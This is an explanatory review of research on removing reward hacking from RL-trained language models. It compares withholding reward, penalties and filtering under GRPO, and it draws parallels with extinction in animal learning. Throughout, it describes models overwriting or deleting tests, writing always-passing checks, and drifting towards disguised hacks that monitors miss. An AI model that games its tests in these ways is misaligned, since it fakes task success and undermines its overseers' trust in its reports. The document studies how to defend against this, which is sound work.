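# Whether withholding reward removes reward-hacking behaviour in reinforcement learning

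## Reward hacking and the ways to train it away

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a scoring rule returns a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Reward hacking occurs when the system learns to earn high reward in a way its designers did not intend. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, retell a well-known case from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where the game's own score served as the reward. The trained boat never finished the race. It circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared, and outscored human players by about 20 percent.

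Psychologists have long treated unwanted learned behaviour by ceasing to reward it, a method they call extinction. It is not obvious whether this works on reward hacking, partly because trainers can withhold reward from a hack in several ways, and these affect the system differently.

### A model that overwrites its tests

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. Code earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and a further 3.0 for passing every test. Each problem statement mentioned that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the answer. This opened a loophole, because if the model's answer defined its own `run_tests()`, the computer ran that version instead of the real one. A version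 that did nothing, or that printed the test cases without checking them, counted as a pass.

Nobody prompted the model to do this, and a hack earned no more reward than a correct solution, yet all ten unmonitored training runs on the standard problem set ended in reward hacking. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists other hacks besides overwriting, including deleting tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs, and exiting early with a success status. It points out that training reinforces these hacks just as it would a real solution.

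The policy is the system's rule for choosing what to do next. In a language model, it is the set of probabilities the model gives to each possible next piece of text. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, here one written answer to one problem. The advantage of a rollout is how much better it scored than expected. Training makes the rollout's text more probable in future if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, and the change is larger when the advantage is further from zero.

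The fourth term, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, is the name of the training algorithm, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO takes its idea of what to expect from the model's other attempts at the same problem. The model writes a group of answers, and the advantage of answer *i* is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

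According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the model becomes more like the answers "marked as correct" and less like the others. The formula includes the rewards but not how each answer earned its reward, so it also reinforces answers that are wrongly marked as correct.

Wong and colleagues used groups of sixteen answers. Suppose that on a hard problem two of the sixteen are correct, four are wrong but overwrite the tests, and ten are wrong and leave the tests alone. The correct answers and the hacks earn 3.5 each, while the plain failures earn 0.5 each for compiling. The mean reward is 1.625 and the standard deviation is about 1.45, so correct answers and hacks both get an advantage of +1.29, and plain failures get −0.77. The update reinforces each hack as strongly as each correct answer, and this group has twice as many hacks.

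The exact use of the term goes back to 2022, when Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They separate the true reward, which expresses what the designers want, from the proxy reward, which the system receives. Write J for the reward a policy earns on average. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

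J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

so that moving from π to π′ looks like progress by the proxy and is a loss by the true reward. Their example is a robot whose owner wants three rooms cleaned and cares about them equally, but which earns reward only for the attic. By the proxy, cleaning the attic alone beats cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (1 against 0). By the true reward it is worse (1 against 2).

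Skalse and colleagues proved that if every policy that chooses its actions by probabilities is allowed, every proxy is hackable except in trivial cases, such as a proxy that gives the same reward for everything. The definition is conservative, as they say, because a pair of rewards counts as hackable even if no realistic training run would find the hack. Still, the result suggests that trainers should not count on writing a reward without loopholes, and that they need a way to deal with hacks as they appear.

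### Five responses to a hack

For a trained system, extinction means that a behaviour that used to earn reward now earns nothing, with no penalty added. One way to do this is to close the loophole. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents across a mixture of tasks, describes isolating and restoring the protected test files so that an agent's edits could not affect its final score. Another is to leave the loophole open and cancel the reward whenever a monitor (a classifier or language model) flags a suspected hack.

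Closing the loophole is not quite equivalent to using a monitor that cancels the reward for any overwriting of the tests. Some answers solve the problem correctly and also overwrite the tests. With the loophole closed, these answers still earn full reward, so the overwriting can persist alongside correct work.

Besides withholding the reward, a trainer can penalise the hack, drop the rollout, interrupt the behaviour or redesign the reward. The table shows each of these applied to the group of sixteen above, on the generous assumption that the trainer identifies all four hacks and misjudges none of the other twelve answers.

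| What the trainer does | Reward recorded for each hack | Advantage of each hack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5 | +1.29 |
| Withholds the reward (extinction) | 0.5, as for any wrong code that compiles | −0.38 |
| Penalises the hack, here by 6.0 | −2.5 | −1.46 |
| Drops the rollout | none | none |
| Interrupts the answer before the overwriting is complete | 0, if the unfinished code does not compile | −0.71 |
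| Redesigns the reward, here to pay 1.0 for passing `run_tests()` and 2.0 for passing a second set of tests out of the model's reach | 1.5 | +0.38 |

The size of the penalty needs watching. In the standard setting of Wong and colleagues, the penalty equals the reward for passing the tests, 3.0. A flagged hack then ends up with 3.5 − 3.0 = 0.5, which is exactly what it would get if the trainer had simply withheld the test reward. A penalty becomes a punishment only when the net reward falls below that of doing nothing, as it does in the table, where the penalty is the double-weight version that they also tried. So some experiments that go under the name of penalties are, for every hack the monitor catches, experiments on extinction. (They differ on false alarms, where a correct answer loses its reward too.)

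Dropping a rollout, which some papers call screening or filtering, differs from extinction, though the hack earns no reward in either case. Under extinction, the hack stays in the group with its reward withheld, scores below the mean and gets a negative advantage, so the update makes it less probable. Dropping excludes the hack from this calculation. Wong and colleagues leave flagged rollouts out of the group's mean and standard deviation and set their contribution to the reward-driven part of the update to zero, keeping only a separate term that holds the model close to its starting point. The hack may still become less probable indirectly, because probabilities sum to one and the remaining twelve answers shift them, but the update neither reinforces nor penalises the hack directly. An experiment in which dropping fails is therefore weak evidence that withholding reward would fail.

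With interruption, the recorded reward depends on how the trainer handles unfinished attempts. A trainer might score the attempt as it stands, record a zero, or discard it, in which case interruption has the same effect on the learning rule as dropping. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a system that checks individual steps for signs that learning from them would induce hacking, and resets the environment every time it rejects one so that the agent can't continue from the suspect position.

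In the table's invented example, the redesigned reward gives the hack well under half of what a correct solution earns. But ten of the sixteen answers earn only 0.5, so the hack still beats the group's mean and its advantage stays positive. On problems the model can rarely solve, a hack can therefore keep becoming more common even though it earns less reward than the intended solution.

All of these measures act on extrinsic reward, which comes from the task. Intrinsic reward is instead computed inside the learning system, for example as a bonus for novelty or for the system's own confidence. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent playing Pokémon Red that earned a bonus for unfamiliar screens. It stayed in the starting town beside animated flowers and water, which kept producing the bonus regardless of what happened in the rest of the game.

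### Prevention and removal

The question of extinction is whether withholding reward removes a hack that a model has already learned. Much of the evidence that people might cite on this question is about prevention, which means stopping a model from learning the hack.

Wong and colleagues start their coding runs from a model that does not yet overwrite tests, so an intervention succeeds there if the model never learns to do so. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a testbed for studying how reward hacking emerges. Removing every hacking example from the data the model imitated before reinforcement learning kept hacking near zero throughout the later run. That is a strong result, but the model had not already learned to hack. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tests its corrected rewards by training new policies from scratch. The corrected rewards do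 not teach the hack, at least over the length of training for which they were built, but the test does not show how they would affect a policy that already hacks.

*MONA* (2025) argues that hacking can be reduced either by steering the agent's exploration away from hacks or by changing the incentives so that training does not reinforce a hack when the agent tries one. Steering exploration does not help with an agent that already hacks, so the experiment began with an agent that always hacked, in a simulated environment called Camera Dropbox. The training method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, adjusts each step only for the reward that step earns immediately, but that reward includes an approval score that accounts for how useful the step will be later. The agent stopped hacking and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as a fresh agent needed. This is the right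 kind of experiment for testing removal, but it used one small environment, so it supports few conclusions about language models.

Withholding reward may not remove a hack even if it can prevent one, because GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of answers. Early in training, hacks are rare, and the group contains plenty of other answers to compare them with. Once a model hacks nearly every time, correct solutions are scarce, and when a group consists entirely of unrewarded hacks, the rewards are all the same and GRPO has nothing to learn from.

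### Four tests of whether a hack is gone

The simplest measure is the hack rate, the share of rollouts that contain a hack. It is informative only if the old loophole still exists, because closing the loophole reduces successful hacks to zero whatever the model has learned. Wong and colleagues keep the loophole open when they evaluate, but change the name of the test function to one of eleven others. This distinguishes a model that looks for the test function and overwrites it from one that writes `run_tests` by rote.

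The measured amount of hacking also depends on how it is counted. Their most common summary figure is the share of training runs that hack, but a run counts as hacking only when hacks outnumber correct answers or correctness collapses. A run whose model overwrote the tests in one answer out of ten and solved the problem in three would not count. Hacks should also be counted independently of the monitor used in training. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) studies settings where a weak monitor can detect some hacks and never flags the others. Penalising the detectable hacks left policies with a high rate of undetectable ones, so the monitor's counts would have wrongly suggested that training had removed the hacking.

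A model could have a low hack rate on the training problems because of something it learned about those problems, so its rate on new tasks is a separate test. Wong and colleagues hold back 238 problems for this test, all with the same kind of loophole. Tasks with new kinds of loophole are a harder test. Dharna and colleagues report that agents rewarded for damage in a StarCraft II benchmark let enemy units regenerate their shields to damage them again. After a patch closed that loophole, the agents continued to hack and broke the simulator.

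The speed of relearning can also help test whether a hack is gone. If the trainer rewards the hack again, a model that has truly lost it should take about as long to find it as a model that never had it. A much faster return would mean that training had suppressed the hack and left most of it in place. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) shows why a single measurement of the hack rate can mislead. It follows two small language models on programming problems where they can rewrite the tests. At first most of their attempts to do so failed, because they wrote checks that their own code could not pass. The models then tried to solve the problems instead. Later they went back to rewriting tests, now with print statements that always pass, and successful hacks dominated the rest of training. A measurement in the middle period might have suggested that the behaviour was extinct.

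Finally, training has to preserve the model's ability at the task, and the trainer has to measure that ability with the loophole closed, since hacks inflate the ordinary score. A model that can no longer write working code may also have a hack rate of zero. Under the harshest penalty that Wong and colleagues tried, which had double weight and grew with the monitor's score, 40 percent of runs degenerated into giving only incorrect answers. In *Countdown-Code*, every intervention brought hacking below 20 percent, but only reward penalties and cleaning the earlier training data preserved performance on the real task.

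## What the learning rules predict when reward is withheld

Whether a hack fades once it stops earning reward depends first on the learning rule, the formula that turns rewards into changes in the system. Under some common rules, an unrewarded behaviour declines towards zero, while under others it doesn't change at all. The simplest case that shows the difference is a system that has learned a hack, is no longer rewarded for it, and has one other behaviour available. In a large neural network, an update to one behaviour also shifts others, so the results from this simple case are better read as directions and rough magnitudes than as forecasts.

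### Learning the value of each action

One family of methods keeps a running estimate, usually called Q, of the reward that each action brings. After each trial the estimate moves a fraction *a* of the way towards the reward *r* that arrived:

Q ← Q + a(r − Q)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between the reward that came and the reward the system expected. Once the hack earns nothing, r is 0, and every trial of the hack multiplies its estimate by (1 − a). After n trials, an estimate that began at Q₀ has become

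Q_n = Q₀(1 − a)^n

Withholding reward produces the smooth decline towards zero that most people picture as extinction, but the decline continues only while the system keeps trying the hack.

Suppose the hack used to earn 1, the intended solution is worth 0.5, and a is 0.1. The hack's estimated value falls to 0.53 after six unrewarded trials and to 0.48 after seven. A greedy agent, which always takes the action with the highest estimate, then switches to the intended solution. It never tries the hack again, so the estimate stays at 0.48.

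That leftover value matters if the intended solution gets worse. If the intended solution starts to earn only 0.3, its estimate drops to 0.46 after two trials and the agent goes back to the hack. If the loophole has reopened by then, a single rewarded trial raises the hack's estimate to 0.53, higher than the intended solution's estimate ever was. An agent that had never learned the hack, starting from zero, would need seven rewarded trials to get past 0.5. This fast relearning distinguishes a suppressed hack from one that is gone, and here it happens simply because the agent stopped collecting evidence about the hack.

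After the agent switches away from the hack, exploration keeps lowering its estimate of the hack's value, but slowly. An agent that picks at random on one trial in ten will try the hack on about one trial in twenty. The estimate falls below 0.05 after 29 unrewarded trials of the hack, 22 of which come after the switch, so the agent needs roughly 440 further trials.

### Updating the policy directly

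Language-model training mostly skips the value estimates and adjusts the policy itself. The simplest such method, called REINFORCE, samples an action and changes the model's parameters θ by

Δθ = α · r · ∇log π(action)

Here α is the step size and ∇log π(action) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more probable. Both are multiplied by the reward, so a hack that earns zero reward produces zero update. However many times the model repeats the hack, those repetitions do not make it less probable.

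The hack may still become rarer if the model sometimes does something else that earns reward, because reinforcing that behaviour makes the hack less likely. If nothing else the model tries on a task earns reward, the hack rate stays the same. At a hack rate of 99 percent, at most one rollout in a hundred can earn reward and so change the model's behaviour.

It also matters what "nothing" means in numbers. Under plain REINFORCE, the 0.5 that an unrewarded hack keeps for compiling in the coding runs of Wong and colleagues would be enough to make it more probable. (They trained with GRPO, so this did not arise.)

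The usual remedy is a baseline, a number b that the algorithm subtracts from every reward, so that r − b replaces r in the formula. If b is 0.3, an unrewarded hack gets an update of −0.3 times its direction and becomes less probable. The baseline doesn't change the average update over very many samples, because its effects on the updates for different actions cancel. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) sets out the algebra. The baseline does change the update from each sample, which matters because training uses samples rather than the exact average.

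A badly chosen baseline can even sustain an unrewarded behaviour. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) studied a choice between an option with a reward of 1 and an option with a reward of 0, with the baseline set at −1. Because 0 is above that baseline, the update reinforced the zero-reward option each time the agent tried it. In 100 runs at each of three step sizes, the share that settled on this option rose with step size, from 5 to 14 to 22 percent. These runs used natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the sampled action, which makes self-reinforcing commitment to one option much easier. For the ordinary update, the paper proves a convergence result in the same problem. The example is therefore mainly a warning that withholding reward has no effect of its own, and that the direction of the update depends on what the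 algorithm compares the reward with.

The same divide appears in how linear transformers learn. These language models store associations in a table that they update as they read a text. *Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) shows that the formulas for updating this table match psychologists' models of animal learning. The simplest formula, the Hebbian rule, adds the product of a cue and its outcome to the table. An outcome of zero adds zero, so presenting the cue alone can never weaken the association. Another design, DeltaNet, updates the table in proportion to the prediction error, which makes it identical to the 1972 Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning. Under this rule, the response to the unrewarded cue shrinks geometrically to zero, as Q does above.

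Qiao proves both statements and then tests them. Unrewarded presentations removed 97 percent of the learned response under the error-correcting rule and none under the Hebbian one. In small trained models, the figures were 96 percent and zero. A third rule, under which all associations fade with time, lost 18 percent, but this was forgetting that would have happened whichever cue was presented. Qiao also finds that relearning under the error-correcting rule is no faster than learning the first time, because the rule has erased the association. The greedy agent did relearn faster, but only because it stopped trying the hack before the association was fully erased.

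These results concern associations that a model forms while reading one text, whereas reward hacks come from the training of its weights. The same algebra applies to both, so a learning rule with no error term cannot respond to a missing reward during training either.

### Groups in which every rollout earns the same

GRPO has an error term, since it subtracts the group's mean from each reward. But it learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all the same, whether the sixteen rollouts all solved the problem or all hacked it for no reward. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that the advantage formula then gives zero divided by zero, which standard implementations set to zero. Mishra and colleagues prove that the gradient for such a group is exactly zero.

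How often this happens is a short calculation. Let h be the hack rate and s the share of honest attempts that succeed. Hacks and failed attempts both earn nothing, so a rollout earns reward with probability s(1 − h), and a group of sixteen contains at least one rewarded rollout with probability

1 − [1 − s(1 − h)]^16

If the trainer instead penalises hacks by scoring them below honest failures, any rollout that isn't a hack provides a contrast, and the probability rises to about 1 − h^16. With s at 20 percent, the two policies compare as follows.

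| Hack rate | Groups with a useful contrast when hacks earn nothing | Groups with a useful contrast when hacks earn less than an honest failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81% | over 99% |
| 90% | 28% | 81% |
| 99% | 3% | 15% |
| 99.9% | 0.3% | 1.6% |

At a hack rate of 99 percent, about 97 groups in 100 give the model no learning signal when the trainer only withholds reward. Penalising hacks makes informative groups nearly five times as common, though still uncommon. Part of the signal from the penalty is also of doubtful value. In a group of fifteen penalised hacks and one honest failure, the failure gets a large positive advantage, so the model learns to stop hacking on that task but not how to solve it.

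When rewards within a group do differ, GRPO gives a rare success a large advantage. In a group with one success and fifteen unrewarded hacks, the success has an advantage of +3.87 and each hack has −0.26. These figures don't depend on the size of the reward, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. For the same reason, doubling a penalty doesn't change the advantages in a group with only two levels of reward. The penalty's size can matter only in groups with three or more levels, or through hacks that the monitor misses.

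Partial credit can cause an update to reinforce a hack even when the trainer has withheld the reward. Suppose a group of sixteen rollouts contains fifteen hacks, which each keep 0.5 for compiling, and one honest attempt, which does not compile and earns 0. The hacks are above the group's mean, so each gets an advantage of +0.26, while the honest attempt gets −3.87. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) describes the general version of this problem, in which options worse than the one a policy has settled on lower the average reward and make the settled option look better than expected.

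*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of imperfect reward checks, reports that groups in which every response gets the same reward are common even when the check is correct, and that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters them out. Filtering saves some computation, but it does nothing to correct the hacking on tasks where the model always hacks, because it removes those tasks from the batch.

### How long a saturated policy takes to recover

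Even with perfect information about the average reward, a policy that hacks nearly every time changes slowly because of how a model represents probabilities. Training adjusts the logit z, the logarithm of the odds of hacking, which determines the hack rate h = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A hack rate of 50 percent corresponds to z = 0, 90 percent to about 2.2 and 99.9 percent to about 6.9.

Let the hack earn 0 and the alternative earn D on average, so that D is the reward gap. The average reward is (1 − h)D. Its slope with respect to z gives the speed of learning under an exact policy gradient, in units where the step size is 1:

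dz/dt = −D · h(1 − h)

The factor h(1 − h) is 0.25 at a hack rate of 50 percent, 0.09 at 90 percent and 0.001 at 99.9 percent. So the more thoroughly the model has learned the hack, the less each update moves it. To get the time from a starting logit x down to a 50 percent hack rate, invert the speed and add up over the distance. Since 1/[h(1 − h)] equals 2 + e^z + e^(−z), the sum is

T = (2x + 2 sinh x) / D

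where sinh x is (e^x − e^(−x))/2. From 90 percent this comes to 13.3/D and from 99.9 percent to 1,013/D, about 76 times as long. For large x the time grows in proportion to the odds of hacking, so each extra nine in the hack rate costs about ten times as much training.

In the general form of the law, which Mei and Osband give for any number of options, each option's logit changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. The probability of a rare option therefore grows slowly, however good the option is.

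GRPO weakens this effect because it divides by a standard deviation that shrinks when rewards are rare. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) derives the equation for the share of bad rollouts under GRPO with on-or-off rewards. Under this equation, the logit of the hack rate h falls at a speed of √(h(1 − h)), so the time to fall from 99.9 percent is only about 12 times the time from 90 percent. That ratio assumes very large groups. With groups of sixteen, every rollout in most groups gets the same reward at the higher hack rates, and summing the expected updates numerically gives a ratio of about 47.

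Supervised training that teaches the model to imitate intended solutions, by contrast, lowers z at speed h, which is near its maximum when the model hacks most. The table gives the time each method needs to reach a 50 percent hack rate from different starting rates, as a multiple of the time it needs from 90 percent. The GRPO times are for the case where the alternative always earns the reward.

| Starting hack rate | Exact policy gradient | GRPO, very large groups | GRPO, groups of sixteen | Imitating intended solutions |
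|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 8 | 3.7 | 6 | 1.8 |
| 99.9% | 76 | 12 | 47 | 2.6 |

Some experimental evidence supports this gap. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved that the expected policy gradient on an input shrinks towards zero as the spread of rewards on that input shrinks, whether the average reward is good or bad. They say this causes trouble in some situations, including when training has to reverse an existing behaviour. To test this without the effects of unlucky sampling, they first trained image and text classifiers to spread their answers over several labels for each example. They then made only one label correct, and for some examples it was one the model had not learned to give. On those examples, reinforcement learning with exact gradients could not reach a high reward in a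 reasonable time, while supervised training did so quickly.

Razin and colleagues also showed that, in a simplified linear model, the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as the inverse square of the reward's standard deviation, while the time supervised training needs grows only with the logarithm of that quantity. The first and last columns of the table follow the same pattern.

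Language models rarely give nearly all their probability to a single output, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge, but the obstacle remains if the likely outputs all earn the same reward. For example, a model can vary its wording and code freely while every version overwrites the tests. A little supervised training may be enough to overcome the obstacle, though the evidence comes from an ordinary question-answering task with no hack to remove. There, a short supervised phase that used 1 percent of the inputs and 40 percent of the usual steps let reinforcement learning reach 96 percent of the reward it achieved after a full supervised phase.

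*An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) calls this condition suboptimal saturation and reports that it arises naturally on tasks whose rewards change during training, as they do for a model whose hack has just stopped earning reward. A saturated policy may also move from the hack to another suboptimal behaviour. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) follows a policy that starts with 94 percent probability on the worst of three options, 5 percent on the second-best and 1 percent on the best. Mei and Osband give the rewards as 0.1, 0.9 and 1.0. The policy moves to the second-best option and takes more than 7,000 iterations to leave it. If the starting probabilities of the second-best and best options are swapped, the policy comes close to the optimum within about 100 iterations. A model that abandons one hack could similarly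 get stuck on a lesser hack that is already a habit.

### A pull towards a reference model

Trainers often penalise the model for drifting away from a fixed reference model. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Whether this KL penalty helps against hacking, as people sometimes expect, depends on the reference model.

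In the two-option case the speed of learning becomes

dz/dt = −h(1 − h) · [D + β(z − z_ref)]

where z_ref is the reference model's own logit for the hack. Learning stops when the bracket is zero, at z = z_ref − D/β. So training can shift the logit by D/β from the reference and no further.

With a reward gap of 0.2 and a β of 0.1, the log-odds of hacking can fall by at most 2. If the reference model hacks 99 percent of the time, the hack rate settles at 93 percent, and further training will not lower it. If the reference model hacks 0.1 percent of the time, the rate settles at about 0.01 percent.

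A clean reference also speeds up the escape from hacking. If the model starts out hacking 99.9 percent of the time and the reference hacks 0.1 percent of the time, the bracket starts at 1.58, compared with 0.2 from the reward alone, so the model initially moves about eight times as fast. The KL term also acts on every rollout, including those in groups where all the rewards are equal and GRPO has no other learning signal.

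The reference is usually the model at the start of the current run. In a run meant to prevent hacking, that model normally doesn't hack. If the trainer discovers a hack afterwards and starts a new run to remove it, the default reference is the model that hacks, so the penalty helps preserve the hack. To avoid this, the trainer would have to use a checkpoint from before the hack appeared as the reference.

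### When the monitor misses some hacks

The discussion so far assumes that hacks receive no reward. When a monitor decides which rollouts lose their reward, it misses some hacks, and these still receive full reward, so hacking is rewarded intermittently.

Set the reward for a successful rollout, honest or hacked, to 1. Let the monitor detect a share d of the hacks and raise a false alarm on a share f of the honest attempts, and let the trainer subtract a penalty w from whatever the monitor flags. An honest attempt succeeds with probability s. The average reward for hacking is then 1 − wd, and for trying honestly it is s − wf. Hacking stops paying only if the second is larger, which rearranges to

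d > (1 − s)/w + f

A detected hack earns 0 when w = 1, which is withholding, and −1 when w = 2, which is a punishment. Suppose honest attempts succeed 20 percent of the time and the monitor wrongly flags 5 percent of all honest attempts. Withholding then works only if the monitor catches more than 85 percent of hacks, while the punishment works above 45 percent. With w = 0.5, the monitor would have to catch more than 165 percent, which is impossible, and the low-weight penalties that Wong and colleagues tried did fail to reduce hacking. *hacktrace* (2026), which subtracts a monitor's graded score from the reward, notes that at weights of 1 or less a detected shortcut can still score higher than an honest failure.

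The inequality is hardest to satisfy on difficult problems. As s approaches zero, the detection rate that withholding requires approaches 1 + f, which is impossible. On a problem the model almost never solves, a hack that the monitor misses one time in twenty still earns more reward on average than an honest attempt.

Subtracting 1 from every flagged attempt leaves an honest failure flagged by mistake at −1, whereas strictly cancelling its reward would leave it at 0. Under strict cancellation, honest attempts earn s(1 − f) on average and hacks earn 1 − d, so the required detection rate drops slightly, from 85 to 81 percent. Rad and colleagues derive the same kind of threshold from a different analysis, in which the direction of learning depends only on whether good rollouts are more likely than bad ones to earn the reward. When they trained a three-billion-parameter model on Python problems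 with deliberately corrupted rewards, accuracy rose if good rollouts were more likely to be rewarded and fell if they were less likely.

Wong and colleagues simulated a monitor that was right 90 percent of the time, with errors at random. In their units, a hack earned 3.5 before a penalty of 3.0, so it was worth 3.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8 on average. At the point where hacking usually began, the model solved about 35 percent of problems honestly, which made an honest attempt worth about 1.25 after accounting for false alarms, more than a hack. By the same arithmetic, with a monitor that is right 70 percent of the time, a hack is worth more than an honest attempt, at 1.4 against 0.65. Wong and colleagues suggest only that this comparison may influence how far a model learns to answer correctly.

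A detection rate above the threshold also does not ensure that the hack disappears quickly. The reward gap D from the saturation formula is now w times the margin by which d exceeds its threshold. With a detection rate of 90 percent and the other numbers as before, D is 0.05 under withholding and 0.9 under the punishment. Under an exact policy gradient, the hack would therefore take 18 times as long to fall to the same level under withholding as under the punishment. A trainer could easily mistake this slow decline for a failure of withholding.

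The detection rate also depends on the version of the hack, and the inequality has to hold for every version. If the monitor catches 95 percent of the blatant versions and 30 percent of a disguised one, using the disguised version still increases expected reward, and training will tend to move the model towards it.

### Five conditions for removal

Brown, Kirch and colleagues, in an analysis posted to the forum LessWrong in 2026, divide the removal of an unwanted behaviour into five stages, any one of which can fail and let the behaviour survive. For a hack that no longer pays, they amount to these conditions:

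1. The situation that sets off the hack occurs during training.
2. The model sometimes tries an alternative there.
3. The alternative earns a higher reward than the hack.
4. The algorithm turns that difference into an update.
5. The update generalises to other situations where the model would hack.

A model that hacks every time does not meet the second condition. The third may not hold if detection is weak or the problem is hard, and the fourth does not hold if the learning rule has no error term or the batch leaves out the relevant groups.

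A trainer who finds a loophole could easily overlook the first condition and delete the affected tasks from the training set. This stops further reinforcement of the hack, but it also removes every occasion on which the model could learn that the hack no longer works. In the value-learning example, the estimate would stay where it was when the tasks were removed.

These equations do not cover generalisation, because they treat the hack as one option with one logit. In a real model, the hack is a sequence of several hundred tokens (short pieces of text), and GRPO assigns the same advantage to each, as Mishra and colleagues show. An update against a hacked answer therefore penalises the ordinary code as much as the lines that overwrite the tests. The reward alone does not determine whether the model learns not to tamper with tests, or only to avoid a certain function name on a certain kind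 of problem.

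## Extinction in animals and people

Under an error-correcting rule, unrewarded behaviour declines smoothly, but the psychological evidence on extinction is less tidy. B. F. Skinner recorded his first extinction curve by accident, when a pellet dispenser jammed and the rat kept pressing the lever without getting food. Its pressing died away in an orderly curve. Later experiments repeatedly found the same decline, but also found that the behaviour often comes back and that ignoring some behaviour doesn't reduce it at all.

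A reinforcer is anything that follows a behaviour and makes it more frequent. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention* examines objections to applied behaviour analysis, the therapy that supplies much of the human evidence. It describes extinction as withholding the particular reinforcer that the behaviour used to produce. A therapist who ignores a behaviour is therefore using extinction only if attention was the reinforcer.

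### The rise at the start

An extinction burst is a temporary increase in a behaviour just after it stops being rewarded. In *Intravenous fentanyl self-administration in male and female C57BL/6J and DBA/2J mice*, mice learned to press a lever for infusions of the opioid fentanyl. In the first session after the lever stopped delivering the drug, they pressed it more than they had before. By the last of seven sessions without the drug, they pressed it significantly less than in the first.

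Extinction bursts are less common than often assumed. *Prevalence of the extinction burst and its attenuation during treatment* (Lerman and Iwata, 1995) reviewed 113 sets of data from applied research and found bursts in 24 percent. The share was 36 percent where extinction was the only treatment and 12 percent where therapists combined it with other procedures. *Side effects of extinction* (Lerman, Iwata and Wallace, 1999) covered 41 people in treatment for self-injury, nearly half of whom showed a burst or an increase in aggression. Bursts appeared in 62 percent of cases with extinction alone and 15 percent with combined treatment, and increases in aggression were also much rarer with combined treatment.

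These figures do not isolate the effect of rewarding an alternative behaviour, because the combined treatments included other procedures too. They are also retrospective, so the people who received extinction alone may have differed from those who received combined treatments.

Whether a study finds an extinction burst also depends on how it defines and measures one. Lerman and Iwata counted a burst only if responding in any of the first three treatment sessions exceeded responding in all of the last five sessions in which the behaviour was still rewarded. Averaging over a session can hide a surge that lasts a minute. *Response‐force changes early in extinction with and without a changing force criterion* measured how hard people pressed a button in the first minute after reward stopped, because earlier work had found that bursts of force become less likely after about 30 seconds. But three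 of ten participants in two comparison groups also briefly pressed unusually hard at the start of sessions in which they were still earning reward, so a brief surge is not always a response to extinction.

### Slower extinction after intermittent reward

A behaviour that was rewarded only some of the time usually lasts longer after the rewards stop than one that was rewarded every time. Behaviorist Book Club's *Comments on lerman and iwata (1996)*, a training site's summary of a short commentary, treats this as settled advice for therapists. The commentary contains no new experiment, so it is evidence of professional opinion but not of the size of the effect.

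One plausible reason is that the rarer the rewards were, the more unrewarded presses an animal needs to detect that they have stopped. If a lever used to deliver a reward on 95 percent of presses, a single unrewarded press is 20 times as likely when rewards have stopped as when they continue at the old rate. If it used to deliver one on 20 percent of presses, the animal needs 14 unrewarded presses in a row for evidence that strong, and at 5 percent it needs 59.

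A simple value estimate predicts the opposite, that a hack rewarded every time will persist longer without reward than one rewarded occasionally. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate for a hack that always earned a reward of 1 takes 22 unrewarded trials to fall to 0.1. The estimate for a hack that earned that reward one time in five starts at about 0.2 and falls to 0.1 in seven trials.

Policy methods can come closer to the animal result if their baseline is a running average of past reward. An unrewarded hack then scores 1 below the baseline after constant reward but only 0.2 below it after intermittent reward, so each failure initially penalises the hack a fifth as much. GRPO calculates a new baseline from each group, so the earlier reward rate does not carry over into it.

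### How the behaviour comes back

An extinguished behaviour can return with time alone, an effect known as spontaneous recovery. Song, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference*, analyse an experiment in which rats heard a tone three times, each time ending in a foot shock. The next day, rats in the standard condition heard the tone 24 times without a shock, and their fear, measured by how much of the tone they spent frozen, declined. A day later they froze no more than at the end of extinction, but after 30 days they froze significantly more, although nothing had happened in between to renew the fear. This experiment tested fear in a group of sixteen rats, but psychologists also report spontaneous recovery of rewarded behaviour.

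An extinguished behaviour can also return after a change of place. This is called renewal, and the psychologist Mark Bouton did much of the research on it. In the basic experiment, an animal learns a behaviour in one chamber, goes through extinction in another that looks and smells different, and then returns to the first, where the behaviour reappears. It can also reappear in a chamber the animal has never seen. What the animal learns during extinction therefore seems to be tied more closely to its surroundings than the original learning was.

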